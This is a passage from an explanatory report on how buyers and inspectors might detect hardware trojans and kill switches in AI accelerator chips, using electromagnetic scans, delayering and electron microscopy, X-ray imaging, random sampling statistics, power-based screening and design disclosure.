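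| ResNet-18 circuit | 2.8 mm² | 187 mW | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| Accelerator | 800 mm² | 700 W | 0.00001% | 0.000003% |

Amgain and colleagues conclude that the trojan is practically impossible to detect because ordinary differences between chips would hide it. They base this on the estimates and did not test any side channel. Their argument is doubtful for the VGG-16 circuit. If power among clean chips had a standard deviation of 1 percent, a chip that used 3.4 percent more power than average would be 3.4 standard deviations above it, so a comparison with clean chips might well reveal the trojan. The argument is much stronger for the ResNet-18 circuit, although the trojan is the same size in both.

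On an accelerator, a probe that isolated 1 square millimetre would pick up circuits using about 0.9 watts. The larger trojan would account for one part in 37,000 of that power, the one-bit version for one part in 109,000, and the hypothetical block for one part in 2,500.

### From test chips to accelerators

By the same estimate of gate size, Amgain and colleagues' three host circuits contain very roughly 0.2 to 6 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, which is between 13,000 and 400,000 times as many. Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs join two large dies in one package. The FPGAs in scanning experiments can also be large chips, but usually little besides the test circuit is active. On a busy accelerator, more than a hundred processing cores draw current at once.

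The test chips also run slowly. An accelerator's clock runs at around 1.5 gigahertz, 75 times faster than the clock in the main backscattering experiment. The Jetson experiments came closer, recovering detailed information at more than 900 megahertz. However, the Orin Nano has only eight active processing cores, and Horvath and colleagues could place the coil right beside the core they wanted to measure.

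The size of the area a probe can isolate therefore matters more than the total number of transistors. In the test with 100 FPGA boards, the smallest dormant trigger that Nguyen and colleagues detected made up 0.19 percent of its circuit. An accelerator has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. The probe would have to isolate an area of no more than 21 million transistors, a square about 0.46 millimetres wide, for the hypothetical block of 40,000 transistors to make up the same share. A 200-transistor trojan like the one in *HAMLOCK* would require a square about 0.03 millimetres wide.

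The probe would need to be about that close to the circuits, but a full-thickness die keeps it further away. Even with the lid and cooler off, an inspector would have to grind away almost half of the silicon to isolate the larger block, and nearly all of it to isolate the smaller trojan.

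## Combining scans with imaging, design disclosure and sampling

An electromagnetic scan can show that a chip's field or reflection differs from what the inspector expected, but not which transistors cause the difference or what they do. A microscope can show the transistors and wires, even in a dormant circuit that draws no current, but the imaging process usually destroys the chip. An inspector could therefore image a few chips, compare the images with the design files, and use scans to check whether the remaining chips match the imaged ones.

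### Taking a chip apart

*SoK* (2026), by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describes how a laboratory recovers a circuit from a finished chip. The laboratory first removes the package. Acid dissolves plastic, and a milling machine can cut away a metal lid that covers several dies. Technicians often sacrifice one chip, cutting through it to see the material and thickness of every layer. They then strip other chips one layer at a time by polishing, chemical etching or ion bombardment. The surface has to stay flat, because uneven removal can leave residue in one place and destroy the layer below in another.

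A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across each exposed layer and records the electrons that come back. One image covers a tiny part of the chip, so the laboratory takes many overlapping images. Software joins them into a map of each layer, lines up the maps of successive layers, and then identifies the transistors, wires and vias (the vertical connections between layers).

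Most digital logic consists of standard cells, which are small circuits, such as AND gates, that designers take from a library and reuse thousands of times. Software can recognise many of these cells by their appearance. It traces the wires between them to produce a netlist, which lists all the gates and their connections.

Small errors can spoil the result. Dust can hide a group of transistors, and software that mistakes two neighbouring wires for one adds a false short circuit to the netlist. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. Only four of the papers they reviewed examine chips made with 22-nanometre technology, introduced around 2012, or anything newer, and none covers the latest type of transistor. Companies and intelligence agencies may be able to do more than they publish, but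 the public evidence comes from chips much older than current accelerators.

### Red Team vs. Blue Team

The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red team vs. blue team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They examined four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. His colleagues, who didn't know what he had changed or where, compared the files with microscope images of the chips and found 37 of the 40 changes.

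In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, list the results for these swaps and compare them with their own analysis of the same images:

| Chip technology | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
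| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

All three misses and more than two-thirds of the false alarms in 2023 came from the 28-nanometre chip. On a chip with features this small, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells.

In total, the 2023 method wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. A person can check that many, but an accelerator with 80 billion transistors has far more cells to scan, equivalent to 20 billion gates at four transistors per gate. Even if only a tenth of these gates needed checking, the same rate would produce more than 600,000 false alarms. At ten seconds each, one analyst would need about ten months of full-time work per chip.

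The method also covers only the lowest layers, which contain the transistors. A factory could evade it by changing only the wiring in the higher layers, so a complete inspection would have to image those layers too.

Dorschel and colleagues improved the analysis by combining up to 50 images of each cell type into a clean pattern of its vias. Their software flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the design. It found all 24 swaps but did badly on the 65-nanometre images, where bright spots looked like vias. Analysing the 28-nanometre chip took roughly a day on a laptop, so preparing and photographing a chip is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing.

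Better microscopes won't solve the whole problem, because some cells with different functions look almost or completely identical in microscope images. Dorschel and colleagues found such cells in all four chips, most often at 28 nanometres. A designer can leave out the worst of them, which in a 28-nanometre test design increased the area by only 0.013 percent and the power by 0.022 percent, but a buyer can't do this for a chip that already exists. Imaging methods that reveal the electrical properties of the silicon could distinguish some of the cells, and might also expose altered transistors like those in Becker and colleagues' trojan, but they are expensive to apply to a whole die.

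### X-ray images

X-rays penetrate much further than electrons, so researchers can use them to image a chip's layers without stripping the layers off. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how, in 2024, a team in Switzerland imaged part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. No X-ray lens is sharp enough for this, so the team moved the sample through a narrow beam in small overlapping steps and recorded the X-ray scattering pattern at each step. An algorithm then calculated the image that would produce all these patterns. The researchers repeated this from many angles to build a three-dimensional image.

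However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the team had to cut it out of the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), a brighter X-ray source could in theory reduce this to an hour. An 800-square-millimetre die would yield about 40 million pieces of this size, and imaging them all at an hour each would still take more than 4,500 years.

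A related method, laminography, works on flat samples. Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes an experiment in which researchers mounted a whole 16-nanometre chip at an angle to the beam. They first imaged an area 300 micrometres square, then zoomed in on a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. They could choose where to zoom in after seeing the overview, which would suit an inspector following up a suspicious scan.

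Even if an electromagnetic scan narrowed the search, the remaining area could take a long time to image. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography*, a paper on speeding up X-ray imaging, reports that the slower method it used as a baseline took 12.5 hours to scan a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip and 362 hours to reconstruct the image on eight GPUs. At that speed, scanning a whole accelerator die would take about 490 years, and scanning even a 1-square-millimetre area left by the electromagnetic scan would take a little over seven months.

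Thickness is another obstacle, because only about one in 6,000 of the 8.8-kiloelectronvolt X-rays used in that experiment would pass straight through a full-thickness die. An inspector would probably have to thin the die or use more energetic X-rays, so the buyer may end up with an unusable accelerator even if the method leaves the circuits intact.

These experiments also need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports progress with a laboratory instrument that can image 160-nanometre features in a chip. An earlier detector took about 240 hours to record the same region. Commercial machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, enough to reveal an extra die or component in a package but not individual transistors. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution,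 Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection. They plan to make the methods faster by using the regular layered structure of chips.

### How many chips to open

If a factory altered only some of the chips, the inspector has to open enough of them to have a good chance of including an altered one. Suppose a share p of a large shipment is altered and imaging finds the change in an altered chip with probability q. Each randomly chosen chip then exposes the trojan with probability pq, and the chance that at least one of n chips does so is

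P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are altered and imaging always finds the change, 300 chips give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The chance falls quickly if alterations are rarer:

| Share of chips altered | Chance with 300 chips, perfect imaging | Chance with 300 chips, imaging that finds half of changes | Chips needed for a 95% chance, perfect imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
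| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | About 30,000 |

The third column is valid only if the misses are independent, as they might be if dust hides different parts of different chips. If the trojan swaps two cells that look identical, imaging will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

The inspector also has to choose the chips at random after delivery, because a supplier that chose them could hand over clean ones. An attacker targeting one customer may alter very few chips. If only one chip in a shipment is altered, the inspector would have to open 95 percent of the shipment for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

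If an accelerator costs $25,000, opening 300 of them destroys $7.5 million worth of hardware. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that detailed inspection takes days to weeks per device. At a week each, one laboratory inspecting one chip at a time would need almost six years for 300.

### Choosing the sample with a scan

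Scans can make the sample much more useful. The inspector scans every chip first, then opens some of those that look unusual. If the scan flags a share d of altered chips and a share a of clean ones, the share of flagged chips that are altered is

p′ = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

If 100 chips in a shipment of 100,000 are altered, a scan that detects 58 percent of altered chips at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag 58 altered chips and about 100 clean ones. The 58 percent figure is the earlier estimate for the largest trojan in Ngo and colleagues' test. Opening ten of the flagged chips at random would give a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, compared with 1 percent for ten chosen at random from the whole shipment. Without the scan, reaching 99 percent would require opening about 4,600 randomly chosen chips.

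This advantage depends on how well the scan detects the trojan. For the hypothetical block of 40,000 transistors, the same kind of test would flag 0.11 percent of infected chips and 0.1 percent of clean ones. Ten flagged chips would then have a 1.1 percent chance of including an altered one, so the scan would add almost nothing.

The inspector should therefore also open a random sample of the chips that the scan did not flag. If the opened chips match the design, their scans become the reference for the rest. A match with that reference is evidence only against alterations large enough for the scan to detect, so the random sample is the only evidence against smaller ones.

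### Screening microcontrollers by their power use

Thummala and colleagues at Cornell University tested a cheap first check of this kind. They measured the power use of an XMEGA microcontroller, a small processor for jobs such as reading sensors, while it encrypted data. They then trained two neural networks on 1,600 recordings of normal firmware. One learned to produce imitation recordings, and the other learned to tell these from real ones. The second could then score how normal a new recording looked, without having seen any examples of tampering.

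With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of normal recordings, the software flagged 93.2 percent of recordings from firmware with four malicious changes. At 5 percent false alarms, it flagged 97.1 percent. The researchers then tested each change separately, at the 1 percent setting:

| Change to the firmware | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|
| Extra calculation when the input starts with a particular byte | 100% |
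| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% |
| One altered bit in each result | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% |

The test program never used the hidden command, so the code behind it didn't run. A dormant kill switch in firmware could escape detection for the same reason.

The perfect score in the first result is suspicious. With random inputs, the particular byte would come first in only one of 256 encryptions, which suggests that the network also reacted to something else, such as a shift in timing. Thummala and colleagues describe the score for the hidden command as no better than chance, but their measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is 0, while chance would give 0.5. A value of 0 means that the network separated the groups perfectly but in the wrong direction, scoring every recording with the hidden command as more normal than every clean one. Some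 unrelated difference between the recordings may have caused this.

All the recordings also came from one chip in one session, and every change was in firmware, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with process variation or added circuitry. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, 1,000 chips from a clean shipment of 100,000 would go to a laboratory that may need a week for each.

Still, the plan for using the results is sensible. Every chip gets a quick electrical test and a power measurement, and only the unusual ones go on to X-ray imaging or dismantling. Recording 2,000 traces took minutes. The buyer can take the measurements without the manufacturer's help, but needs some chips known to be genuine to train the software.

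### When the designer is under suspicion

Matching a chip to its design files doesn't reveal a hidden function that the designer added, because the files would contain it as well. The comparator in the secret-number example might appear in the files under a harmless name such as "test register".

Someone therefore has to examine the design itself. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a rogue designer can add a malicious function at any stage, and that finding a few malicious lines among hundreds of thousands is extremely difficult. *Evil from Within* (2023), which presents a trojan for machine-learning hardware, notes that an inspector who recovers the netlist from a chip faces the same task without the names and comments that help a reader of source code. It suggests publishing designs so that anyone can check them.

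*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, sets out how rival states could inspect each other's use of AI chips, even if a chip's designer, manufacturer and owner were all working together to deceive the inspectors.

The designer would first disclose the relevant parts of the design. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, remove and image the layers, and check that they match the disclosed layout. They would also extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the disclosed netlist. They could instead rerun the software that turned the source code into a layout, but this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the result may vary between runs. Baker and colleagues list the full comparison between a scanned chip and its source code as an open research problem.

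The inspectors would also have to search the disclosed design for backdoors. Besides ordinary tests and hired attackers, Baker and colleagues suggest formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design has a stated property for every possible input. An inspector could try to prove that the arithmetic units' clock stops only when the chip overheats or its owner turns it off. The proof would fail if the design contained the comparator, and the verification software could in principle find the secret number that stops the clock without trying all 2^64 possibilities. The software could also reveal a shutdown that requires a digital signature if the inspector set it to assume that the signature is valid and then checked what the chip could do.

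But a proof covers only the property the inspector thought to state. A chip proven never to stop its clock might still give wrong answers on command. Formal verification also takes a lot of skilled work and is hard to apply to complex hardware, so Baker and colleagues propose it for narrow designs, such as a chip's security module. They expect progress in AI to make it cheaper and more widely applicable.

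Firmware needs its own checks. A chip can report which firmware it is running, but malicious firmware could falsify the report. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors may have to image the memory that holds the chip's first startup code.

### The price in secrecy, time and chips

Disclosing a chip's design exposes the work that gives its designer an advantage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips and buyers may value a chip they can check. X-ray imaging also makes designs harder to keep secret. Anthony Levi, who helped develop the laminography method, said that with this technology "hiding intellectual property in a chip is over", according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019).

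As a compromise, a secure computer could compare the files and reveal only whether they match. But the inspectors would need independent reasons to trust that computer, including its chips.

Baker and colleagues propose saving time by working in parallel. For a chip with 100 layers, a laboratory could grind each of 100 copies down to a different layer and image them all at once. This works well if every copy contains the same trojan. If only 1 percent of copies are altered, and the change is in a single layer, the laboratory would need about 300 chips for each layer, or 30,000 in total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

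Inspectors could also image only selected parts of a chip. Checking the security module that reports what the chip is doing might be enough for Baker and colleagues' purpose. A buyer worried about kill switches would have to check the rest of the die too, because the hidden function could be anywhere on it.

### What a buyer can do alone

A buyer without the designer's cooperation can still take chips apart and extract the circuit. If the designer put the same function in every copy, the buyer doesn't need a large sample. *Evil from Within* notes that states have the resources for such an investigation. They could start with the wires that can stop the clock, cut the power or reset the chip, and trace back everything that controls them. This would be much less work than understanding the whole accelerator, but it could miss a trojan that disables the chip less directly, such as by sending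 data to the wrong place.

In 2012, researchers found an undocumented backdoor in a finished chip, Actel's ProASIC3, which has military uses. The backdoor let an attacker extract secret keys and change the chip's configuration. The ProASIC3 was far simpler than an AI accelerator.

Scanning the remaining chips would help only against a few specially altered units. As another safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on hardware from different suppliers. A trojan that changed the results from one supplier's chips would make them differ from the other's. If a kill switch disabled one supplier's chips, the other's could keep working.

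If an investigation found a kill switch, the buyer could prove it without the designer's help. In the H20 dispute, for example, a Chinese laboratory could publish images of the suspicious circuit and its position on the die, and laboratories elsewhere could open their own H20s to check for it.
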